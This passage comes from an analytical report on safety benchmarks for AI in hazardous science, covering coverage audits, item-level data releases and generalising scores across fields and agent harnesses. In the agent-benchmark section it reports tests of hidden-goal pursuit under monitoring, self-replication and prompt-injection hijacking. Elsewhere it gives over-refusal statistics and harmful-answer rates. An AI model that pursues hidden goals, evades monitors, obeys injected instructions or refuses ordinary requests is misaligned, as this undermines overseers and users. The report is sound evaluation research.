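The error matters because the researchers then combined classes into broader risks. They report that 3,396 questions, or 1.7%, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Only 17 of these are in the class for those threats. The rest come from more general classes, including more than 1,800 questions with the doubtful label. The code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so the researchers had to decide that themselves.

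They volunteer that one count is inflated, because most of the 9,502 questions on processing other media contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words.

The EU's list is also too coarse to reveal many gaps in a benchmark's coverage of hazardous science. It puts all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one class and has no class for laboratory accidents. A benchmark could have items in all 13 classes and still omit nearly everything that goes wrong in a chemistry laboratory.

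The main objection to *Bench-2-CoP* is that it examined general question sets not designed to test for these dangers. Its own table of benchmarks in developers' reports shows OpenAI and Anthropic using specialised tests from SecureBio, which the audit left out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published a month before the audit, lists five tests of AI research skills, including PaperBench and OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. It also lists a 30-page alignment assessment covering hidden goals and self-preservation. According to Epoch AI, automatically graded question sets made up only about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations and 50% of OpenAI's, so an audit of questions would miss the rest.

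Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests, but reply that the public can't use such tests to hold a company to account. That answer is reasonable for confidential tests, but developers had described these other tests in public documents. The zeros therefore show that popular general benchmarks are poor evidence of safety, but not that developers had no tests for these capabilities.

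### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Li and colleagues' May 2026 analysis of 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents includes specialised tests for two of the three capabilities with no questions. RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, and SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can pursue a hidden harmful goal while another system monitors it.

Li and colleagues coded a benchmark as having primary coverage of a risk if it was designed to test that risk, and secondary coverage if some of its test cases only touch on it. The first author read every paper and assigned the codes, and then three language models checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the 450 codes, which include codes for five related works outside the main 40. This check is weaker than having a second person code the benchmarks independently, because the models could see the original codes. Li and colleagues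 warn that the 99.1% figure probably overstates reliability.

Direct misuse, hidden instructions in an agent's data, misuse of tools and misaligned goals each have four or five benchmarks with primary coverage. For the other six categories, the analysis also describes what is missing:

| Risk | Benchmarks with primary coverage | What is thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Errors that spread from one agent to another |
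| Memory | 7 | Safety instructions that disappear when an agent summarizes its history |
| Privacy | 6 | Tests of privacy separate from other risks |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | Deception in realistic settings |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Most hazards outside the home |
| Robustness | 0 | Consistent behaviour when the wording changes |

The three benchmarks on physical surroundings mostly simulate households. None includes a laboratory, so they don't cover robotic laboratories even though they are in the relevant category. The gap in memory coverage also matters for laboratories, because an agent that runs equipment overnight may have to summarize its own history and could lose the instruction to ask before changing a safety limit.

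Many of the 40 benchmarks also resemble each other. Thirty-four run in sandboxes, and 26 give the agent a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety without checking whether the agent does anything useful, so an agent that refused every request would look safe on them.

Benchmarks for the same risk can give different results. In Li and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, described earlier, two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. AgentDojo's attacks worked every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while InjecAgent's never worked on any of the three. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it barely distinguishes between the models. Both benchmarks would count in a coverage table as tests of hidden instructions, and a developer could report whichever gives the better result.

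Kendall's W for all four rankings is 0.10, lower than the average of 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would give. Part of the reason is that models that did well on AgentDojo tended to do badly on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. With so few models, that pattern could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for comparing six pairs of benchmarks.

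### What developers should publish

Outsiders can judge a benchmark's coverage only if they know which tasks it is meant to represent. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. One criterion is that developers describe the threat model, including the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities that would help. For full credit, they must also explain why the test suits that threat model and mention any major limitations.

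In the standard's example, a small group with about $15,000 to spend is trying to make one of the most strictly regulated pathogens. No member has more than an undergraduate degree in science or a related field. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major obstacle for many such groups, so it would worry if a model gave clear, expert-level advice on them. Readers can tell from this statement that the universe excludes state weapons programmes, accidents and unrequested acts by research agents. They can also tell that the developer has focused on one obstacle and would need other tests for the rest of the attack.

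In another example in the standard, an imagined developer admits to overcoverage, explaining that about 30% of its questions concern techniques that most misuse probably wouldn't require.

But none of the criteria asks which tasks in the threat model have no items, so a developer could satisfy all 28 without reporting undercoverage. The standard also grades only the reporting, which means that a clear report about a badly designed test can get full marks. A short coverage statement would help with the first problem. Here is an invented one for a benchmark on automated chemistry:

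> This benchmark covers accidents that an AI agent could cause while running heated reactions overnight. It does not cover deliberate misuse. We based our task list (version 2, June 2026) on a fault tree and incident records from two laboratories. It has 60 tasks in six stages. After filtering, 45 tasks have at least one item. Ten of the other 15 concern waste disposal, which our simulator cannot represent.

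Readers can calculate from this that the benchmark covers 75% of the listed tasks, and they can see where the largest gap is. Readers who disagree with the list can identify which parts they dispute.

Developers already have trouble with less demanding requirements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on example items and on detailing how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Luca Righetti is the contact author for both it and the standard. It also covers only reports from spring 2025. Benchmark designers also leave out information. In the catalogue by Li and colleagues, 26 of 45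 entries lack basic facts such as the number of tasks or tools.

Official guidance may eventually help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and took comments until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, doesn't cover how to build evaluations, interpret results or test agents, which are the topics on which someone defining a task universe would most want advice.

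### Releasing results for each item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish each item together with the test conditions, the models' answers and their scores. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 items. An auditor can use such data to reclassify the items and calculate a score for each new class, without asking the developer to rerun any tests.

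Results for individual items can also show that a large class covers less than its size suggests. The OpenEval team examined 1,000 questions from a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which. They grouped the questions whose results varied together across models, and the three groups largely matched the correct answers: "sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat". Models' scores apparently depended partly on which animal they tended to name. A coverage audit would have counted all 1,000 as questions on deduction. NIST AI 800-3 used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can estimate the difficulty of individual items.

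One objection to publishing items is that developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. The proposal suggests withholding some items, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing items after a fixed delay. A delay works for ordinary exam questions, which matter less once a new test replaces them, but a question about making a weapon is no safer to publish a year later.

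Evaluators could publish a row for each dangerous item that gives its class, format, severity and scores but omits its text. Outsiders could then count the items and change the weights, but they couldn't check whether each item is in the right class. The 245 questions from BBQ show why that check matters. Evaluators may also have to keep some class names secret, as Marshall and colleagues did for one of BioTIER's themes.

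### Checking a secret task list

Coverage is hardest for outsiders to check when the task list itself is dangerous to publish. Only vetted users can see the ordered list of 117 tasks in the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, so others must rely on descriptions of it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), for example, describes the schema's framework as explicitly including attackers' levels of capability. The framework does use writers with different levels of expertise, but the tasks aren't labelled by actor, which is hard to notice without seeing the labels.

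Vetted access lets a few outsiders read everything, so they can find even a single missing task. But they may not be able to publish what they find. Vetting also tends to favour people with the same training and careers as the benchmark's authors, so they are likely to overlook the same things.

Publishing just the upper levels of the list still lets anyone look for a missing category. The published part of the schema includes all nine categories, the number of tasks in each, and 16 of the 27 elements. Readers can see that there are 24 acquisition tasks, but they can't tell whether any involves an automated laboratory that takes orders online.

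In an outside audit, an independent organization reads the full list and publishes its conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a similar process for sensitive details of an evaluation, in which the developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to a third party such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party. A statement that the list "appears comprehensive" would be weak evidence, because experts are poor at noticing missing branches when they look at a draft.

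The auditor could instead write its own list before seeing the secret one, then use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of tasks. Suppose it lists 50 tasks and finds that 40 of them are among the 117 on the secret list. The estimate is 117 × 50 / 40, or about 146, so the secret list is missing roughly 29 tasks. The number missing is probably higher if the auditor and the authors have similar backgrounds. The auditor can publish all of these numbers without revealing any tasks.

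Readers would still have to trust the auditor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. A government body could do the checking instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, though it will start with models that process images as well as text.

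If a full task list would be dangerous to publish, benchmark developers could sensibly publish its upper levels and the number of tasks in each, and have an outside auditor check the rest. Vetted access would be reserved for researchers who need the tasks themselves, for example to write new items.

### When to revise the list

Evaluators should reconsider a task list when a new tool changes what people or agents can do. Liu and colleagues recommend basing threat models on future capabilities enabled by new technology, as well as on past bioterrorism attempts. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that current evaluations do not measure the added risk from biological design tools, and its tasks have AI agents use such tools. A list based on what a chatbot can explain might leave out tasks like these.

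New laboratory automation should trigger a review even if the AI model stays the same. If an agent that previously only wrote procedures gets permission to run the equipment, its tasks expand to include execution, monitoring and emergency response. The same applies when an agent gets a budget or access to other people's data.

Evaluators should also review the list after an accident, a near miss or a red-team result that doesn't fit any of its classes. If they based the list on laws or official standards, they need to watch for changes in those. *DRYLAB-Bench* takes its eight risk categories partly from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A category from a revoked order may still describe a real danger, but the evaluators can no longer justify it by citing the order alone.

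High scores alone are a reason to write harder items, but not necessarily to change the list of tasks. Noticing a faulty temperature probe is part of running a reaction safely, even if every model passes the questions about it.

Revising the task list can change a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model handles 80% of 100 listed tasks safely, and the evaluators add 25 tasks on robotic equipment, of which it handles 40% safely. Its overall score falls to 72%. Evaluators should therefore number each version of the list and test at least one older model on the new version, so that readers don't take a drop caused by the added tasks as a sign that a model is less safe.

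## What a score says about fields that were not sampled

A coverage audit can show that a benchmark has no geology items, but not how a model would do in geology. People who use the score have to make some assumption about the untested fields, and many will assume they are like the tested ones. Whether that is right depends on how much results vary between fields and how the evaluators chose which fields to test.

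### Crossing a river by way of an island

Suppose evaluators draw 40 items at random from a list of hazardous chemistry tasks. The results support a conclusion about the whole list, with a calculable margin of error. They don't support the same kind of conclusion about geology, because no geology task could have been selected. To apply the results to geology, the evaluators need a reason to think the two fields are alike.

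In *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, a mathematical paper on experiments with several factors, Cornfield and Tukey (1956) compare generalizing from an experiment to crossing a river by way of an island. Statistics provides the bridge from the observations to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to provide the bridge from the island to the far bank. For example, if an experiment uses one race of one species of fruit fly, statistics can support a conclusion about that race, but the geneticist usually wants to draw a conclusion about the species, or about insects in general.

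A benchmark with a fixed budget can cover more fields by including fewer items in each. Extending the result to fields that were not sampled then takes less extrapolation, but the statistical inference from the items to the sampled fields is weaker. This trade is a good one when nobody has a convincing argument for extending the result.

Lee Cronbach and three co-authors developed a general method for such questions, generalizability theory, in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. They treat a score as one of many observations that would have served equally well. They call each way those observations could differ a facet, using the word much as Guttman did. For a benchmark, the facets could include the item, the field, the judge who marks the answer, and the software around the model.

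In generalizability theory, the universe of admissible observations contains everything the evaluators would accept as interchangeable with what they observed, such as any answer to any item on their chemistry, biology and physics lists. The universe of generalization contains everything the claim is about. If a developer says that a model is "safe for scientific use", the second universe includes geology and the first does not, so the data provide no estimate of the error in extending the result to geology.

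A facet, such as field, can be fixed or random. Fields are fixed if the claim concerns only the fields in the test, and random if those fields stand in for others. Evaluators can treat fields as random only if they drew them by chance from a list or can give a good reason why their selection resembles such a draw.

Speed (2002), in *John W. Tukey's contributions to analysis of variance*, credits Tukey with pioneering the use of finite populations in this kind of analysis. When the list of fields is finite, treating the fields as fixed and treating them as random are two ends of a scale. If evaluators draw 6 fields from a list of 31, they have tested about a fifth of it, so the uncertainty from the choice of fields is somewhat smaller than for an endless list, and it disappears if they test all 31.

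### More items or more fields

Say that evaluators draw several fields at random from a long list, then draw the same number of items at random within each. The variance of the model's average score is

*V*(field) / number of fields + *V*(item) / (number of fields × items per field)

*V*(field) measures how much the model's true success rates differ between fields, and *V*(item) measures how much single answers vary within a field. The standard error is the square root of their sum. Adding items reduces only *V*(item).

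In this invented example, fields contribute 0.02 to the variance and items contribute 0.19. These values fit a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks overall, because a single right-or-wrong answer then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the sum of the two.

| Design | Total items | Standard error for the tested fields only | Standard error for all fields on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fields × 40 items | 240 | 2.8 points | 6.4 points |
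| 6 fields × 400 items | 2,400 | 0.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 24 fields × 10 items | 240 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

Writing ten times as many items reduces the error for the wider claim by only 0.6 points, whereas spreading the original 240 items over 24 fields reduces it by 2.4 points.

In practice, adding a field costs money because the evaluators have to find experts and build a task list. The best number of items per field is the square root of (*V*(item) / *V*(field)) × (cost of adding a field / cost of one item). If adding a field costs as much as writing 40 items, this gives √(9.5 × 40), or about 20 items per field. Evaluators who write 500 items for each field are almost certainly spending too much on items, unless they also want precise results for each field.

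All of this concerns the average success rate over many fields. A user who works in one untested field needs to know the success rate in that field, and testing more items in other fields does not bring it closer to the average. With *V*(field) at 0.02, a typical distance from the average is √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. If the fields' success rates are roughly normally distributed, about a third of fields are further from the average than that.

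The formula also assumes that fields were chosen at random, which no benchmark in this report has done. Evaluators choose fields because they know experts in them, because regulators have published lists, or because a database can supply thousands of questions. The formula can still give a minimum for the uncertainty in the result, but it can't correct for a biased choice of fields.

### When every tested field looks safe

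Some developers will want to report that they found no unsafe field at all. If a share *q* of all fields is unsafe, the chance that *n* fields drawn at random all turn out safe is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Fields tested, all safe | Share of fields that could still be unsafe |
|---|---|
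| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

A short list of fields helps a little. If the 6 fields come from a list of 31, up to 11 of the 31 (35%) could be unsafe.

These limits assume that the test always detects an unsafe field. Suppose a field is "unsafe" if the model gives a dangerous answer to at least 5% of requests, and the evaluators try 40 requests per field. A field with a rate of exactly 5% would produce 40 harmless answers about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If the test can miss an unsafe field this often, six clean fields are consistent with up to 45% of fields being unsafe, instead of 39%.

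The limits also assume random selection, and a selection that looks sensible but isn't random can be much more misleading. In the SOSBench results, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of the prompts in biology, chemistry, physics and psychology. A team that tested only these four fields and set its maximum acceptable rate at 20% would have reported that the model passed. The other two fields in the benchmark, medicine and pharmacology, had rates of 33% and 42%.

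### How much fields differ in practice

Jiang and colleagues ran all 3,000 SOSBench prompts on 26 models and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer broke a detailed safety policy. The table below gives the rates of harmful answers for four of the models. Its last row estimates the standard deviation between fields after subtracting the variation expected from having only 500 prompts per field.

| Field | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning |
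|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10.8% | 37.4% | 81.4% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 12.2% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 15.8% |
| Medicine | 33.2% | 57.0% | 80.6% | 12.6% |
| Pharmacology | 41.8% | 85.0% | 96.4% | 11.2% |
| Physics | 10.4% | 41.0% | 87.2% | 11.0% |
| Psychology | 14.2% | 49.8% | 80.6% | 7.2% |
| Spread between fields | 13 points | 19 points | 6 points | 3 points |

GPT-5's variance between fields is about 0.018, close to the invented value above. DeepSeek-R1's scores vary less between fields, mainly because it does badly in all of them. Claude's scores are also similar across fields, but because it does fairly well in all of them. Of the four patterns, only Claude's would reassure somebody about a seventh field.

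The published margins would be much wider if the fields were treated as random rather than fixed. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-5's overall rate as 20.4%, with a 90% margin of 1.2 points. Their calculation treats the 3,000 prompts as one sample, so the margin applies to these six fields. If the six had been drawn at random from a long list, the margin for the whole list would be about 11 points.

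*SafeSci* shows even larger differences. Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models on five random draws of 3,000 questions. On the questions that a model should refuse, three of the best-known models had these refusal rates:

| Field | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16% | 68% | 92% |
| Biology | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Medicine | 27% | 13% | 44% |
| Materials | 6% | 95% | 96% |
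| Engineering | 7% | 42% | 25% |
| Physics | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| Psychology | 3% | 13% | 23% |

The standard deviation between fields is 26 points for GPT-5.2 and about 34 for the other two. Some of this may be noise, because a simple random draw of 3,000 questions would include about 11 psychology questions that a model should refuse and only one or two such engineering questions. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers sampled these fields more heavily. But noise can't explain most of the pattern, since psychology has the lowest refusal rate, or ties for it, in 19 of the 24 models.

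Results on safety knowledge vary less across fields. Gemini 3 Pro answered 80–86% of such questions correctly in six of the seven fields. In biology it scored 57% and also refused 45% of these ordinary questions. For this model, knowledge scores would be a safer guide to a new field than refusal rates.

As with physics, the two benchmarks cover different kinds of psychology. Psychology is the worst field for most models on *SafeSci*, which uses questions about manipulating and controlling people and counts refusals. It is one of GPT-5's better fields on SOSBench, which starts from diagnoses and scores whether the answer is harmful. Even a claim that a benchmark covers psychology therefore applies only to the kind of psychology in its items.

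*SciHazard* could have added evidence by reporting results for each of its 12 disciplines, but it reports them only by model and type of system. Its 2,400 hazardous questions average 200 per discipline, enough to give each discipline's refusal rate a standard error of at most 3.5 points. The researchers could publish those rates without new tests. The paper's limitations section also lists areas that the 12 disciplines don't fully cover, such as parts of quantum materials engineering and AI-driven synthetic biology.

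Most of the models in these comparisons now have successors. Training may have narrowed some of the gaps, but the old results can't show which ones.

### The same model in different agents

The software around the model is another facet, and evaluators often leave it out of their claims. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested it directly by giving 50 harmful chemistry requests from *SafeSci* to the same four OpenAI models, both alone and inside five agent harnesses. A harness is the instructions and programs that connect a model to scientific tools and organise its work.

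Each system answered every request three times, and the researchers counted a request if at least one answer was harmful. The table shows the results for requests submitted exactly as written.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
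| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Testing GPT-5.2 alone would have given the right answer for STELLA and a completely wrong one for DrugAgent. Most of the other combinations stayed within a few points of the model alone, so the result doesn't show that agents are more dangerous in general. The effect depends on which model goes into which harness, so a laboratory couldn't learn much about its own harness from an average over harnesses.

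Scientific ability doesn't predict the change in safety either. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 76% with STELLA and 28% with DrugAgent. DrugAgent made it less safe on these requests, but STELLA didn't.

GPT-6-Luna looks stable across all five harnesses, but refusals may not be the only reason for its low rate of harmful answers. It explicitly refused only 46% of the requests on its own and only 9% with DrugAgent, and many of its other answers may have been incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a reliable protection as models improve.

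The study has the same limits as the benchmarks it criticises. Its 50 requests all come from one field and ask for similar help. As in ABC-Bench, the published standard errors reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same items, not the choice of those items. GPT-5.5 also acted as the judge throughout. The jump from 2% to 72% is too large for these problems to explain, but the study can't show whether DrugAgent would have the same effect on biology requests.

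*SciHazard* provides some support from other fields. Its deep research agents had an average harm score 32.3% higher than that of ordinary models. Here too, the effect depended on the combination of model and agent framework. WebThinker raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 1.33 to 2.52 out of 5, while DeerFlow lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score from 0.98 to 0.66. Qwen with DeerFlow refused fewer of the hazardous questions than Qwen alone (52.5% against 64.9%), but the answers it did give were much less harmful on average. Qwen with DeerFlow also refused 88% of the harmless questions, against 17% for Qwen alone.

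### Do the fields share a skill?

People who extend a result to a new field often argue that both fields require the same skills, so a model that can convert units, follow a long procedure and recognise a dangerous request in chemistry should be able to do the same in geology.

The SOSBench results lend this some support. Across the 26 models, a model's average rate of harmful answers in the other five fields correlates at 0.92 with its rate in pharmacology. A model that is much safer than another in those five fields will probably be safer in pharmacology too.

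But a correlation like this supports a claim about which model is safer and gives little evidence of how safe either one is. The average rate of harmful answers was 22 points higher in pharmacology than in the other five fields. An evaluator could rank the models almost perfectly without any pharmacology items and still greatly underestimate how often they give harmful answers in that field.

A skill that looks general may be narrower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 87% of *SafeSci*'s risky biology questions, but also 93% of the ordinary ones. In chemistry, it refused 68% of the risky questions and 8% of the ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate certain biological terms, such as the names of viruses, with refusing. That habit raises a model's score on risky biology questions, but it wouldn't help in a field whose dangerous requests contain no such terms.

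The same paper includes a nearly direct test of the argument. The researchers trained three smaller models on 1.5 million examples, including more than 108,000 risky requests in chemistry, biology, medicine and materials. Psychology had about 1,000 risky requests, physics 960 and engineering only 45. If refusing dangerous requests were one skill, training on the fields with many risky requests should also have taught the models to refuse in the fields with few.

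| Change in refusal rate after training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +46 points | +45 points | +45 points |
| Biology | +54 points | +53 points | +31 points |
| Medicine | +73 points | +38 points | +28 points |
| Materials | +33 points | +55 points | +12 points |
| Engineering | +3 points | +12 points | +5 points |
| Physics | +5 points | +37 points | −4 points |
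| Psychology | −6 points | +3 points | +1 point |

The training made little difference in the three small fields, except in physics for Qwen3-14B. The experiment used fairly small models and one training method, so larger models might generalise better. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that safety training in well-covered fields carries over to the others.

### Similar tasks in different fields

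A more modest argument is that results carry over between fields when the tasks have the same structure. Noticing that a temperature reading has stopped changing is much the same task for a chemical reactor, a ceramics furnace and a cell incubator. A model that handles the first two correctly will probably handle the third.

Extending a score to unsampled fields works best for narrow claims about accidents. Evaluators can check such a claim by writing matched items that keep the research step, the fault and the available information the same and change only the field. If the model's results agree across five fields, evaluators have some reason to expect the same in a sixth. The claim would cover only that kind of fault at that step, not the model's safety in the sixth field in general.

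The weakness is that two tasks can have the same structure but pose different dangers, and the model has to respond correctly to each. In one field the safe response to a stuck reading may be to turn off the heat, while in another a sudden loss of heat could ruin the containment. A programmer may therefore treat two items as equivalent when a specialist might not.

For misuse, the structure of a task seems to matter even less. All of *SafeSci*'s risky materials questions are requests to make a hazardous material more destructive, and three of its five risky biology tasks are requests to make a pathogen more harmful. GPT-5.2 refused 75% of the risky questions in biology and 6% in materials, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 87% and 95%. The comparison is rough because the other two biology tasks are about gene editing. But the gap for GPT-5.2 is so wide that the subject must affect its refusals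 much more than the form of the request does.

In the agent study, the results for GPT-5.2 alone did not carry over to GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent, even though the tasks were identical. An argument from structure therefore has to cover the system as well as the tasks.

### Leaving out one field at a time

Evaluators can test how well their benchmark predicts scores in a field it didn't sample. They set one field aside, use the others to predict its score, compare the prediction with the actual score, and repeat this for every field. The errors show how far off a prediction for a new field might be.

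No published benchmark of hazardous science seems to report such a test, but anyone can run a simple version with published scores. The table does this for GPT-5 on SOSBench, using the average score on the other five fields as the prediction for each field.

| Field left out | Predicted rate of harmful answers | Actual rate | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 22.4% | 10.8% | −11.6 points |
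| Chemistry | 22.1% | 12.2% | −9.9 points |
| Medicine | 17.9% | 33.2% | +15.3 points |
| Pharmacology | 16.2% | 41.8% | +25.6 points |
| Physics | 22.4% | 10.4% | −12.0 points |
| Psychology | 21.7% | 14.2% | −7.5 points |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 15 points. On *SafeSci* it is 28 points for GPT-5.2 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the biology results, for example, one would predict that GPT-5.2 refuses 11% of risky biology questions, but it refuses 75%.

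Results from other models can improve the prediction. On average, the other 25 models' rate of harmful answers was 22 percentage points higher in pharmacology than in the remaining fields. Adding this to GPT-5's 16% gives 38%, which is 4 points from the true figure. Over all 26 models, the same adjustment cuts the typical error in pharmacology from 24 points to 11. But it requires pharmacology results from other models, so it can help predict a new model's result in a familiar field but not in a field nobody has tested.

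Related fields can make this kind of test too easy. Medicine and pharmacology have a lot in common, so when only one is left out, the other makes it easier to predict than a new field would be. When both are left out, the prediction for pharmacology drops to 12% and the error grows to 30 points. To learn about distant fields, evaluators should leave out whole groups of related ones.

A harder problem is that somebody chose every field in the test. The reasons for choosing a field, such as public concern, official lists and available data, also give developers reason to train their models on it. Jiang and colleagues found that most models did relatively well in biology or chemistry and worse in fields that earlier benchmarks covered less. If this is a general pattern, untested fields will tend to be less safe than tested ones, and checking predictions by leaving out one tested field at a time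 will make them look better than they are. Physics is a partial exception, since GPT-5 had its lowest rate there.

To reduce this bias, evaluators can write down predictions for some fields outside the benchmark, then ask someone else to choose two or three of those fields and write the items. This takes more work than reusing old scores, but a prediction that holds up is much better evidence when the designers didn't choose the field.

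### Three claims and what each needs

Imagine a benchmark with 24 fields and 10 items in each, on which a model in an ordinary chat product gives harmful answers 30% of the time. The variances are the same as in the first example. With enough supporting evidence, the developer could make any of these claims:

1. "In the 24 fields we tested, the model gives harmful answers to about 30% of the requests on our task lists, give or take 6 points."
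2. "Across all 120 fields on our list, the model gives harmful answers to about 30% of such requests on average, give or take 8 points."
3. "In any one field on our list that we did not test, the rate is probably within 10 points of the figure we predict for that field."

Supporting the claim about the tested fields requires a task list for each field, a random draw of items from each list and a reliable way to judge the answers. The developer should also name the exact system tested and publish the rate for each field, although ten items are too few to learn much about any one field. If someone later builds the model into an agent, the agent needs its own test.

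To support the claim about all 120 fields, the developer also needs to list the fields where others can inspect them and draw the 24 from that list at random. The margin has to include the variance between fields. A developer who chose the 24 by hand can still publish the average, but should describe it as the average of those 24 and say how they were chosen.

A claim about a single untested field needs a prediction rule that is much more accurate than the overall average. With a standard deviation of 14 points between fields, the average would be off by as much as 30 points in some fields. To stay within 10 points about 95% of the time, the rule would have to account for roughly seven-eighths of the variance between fields. The developer would have to publish the rule's errors on groups of related fields left out when fitting it, and show that the rule works in new fields that other people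 picked. None of the results above come close to that, so for now a laboratory working in an untested field should have the system tested there before relying on it.
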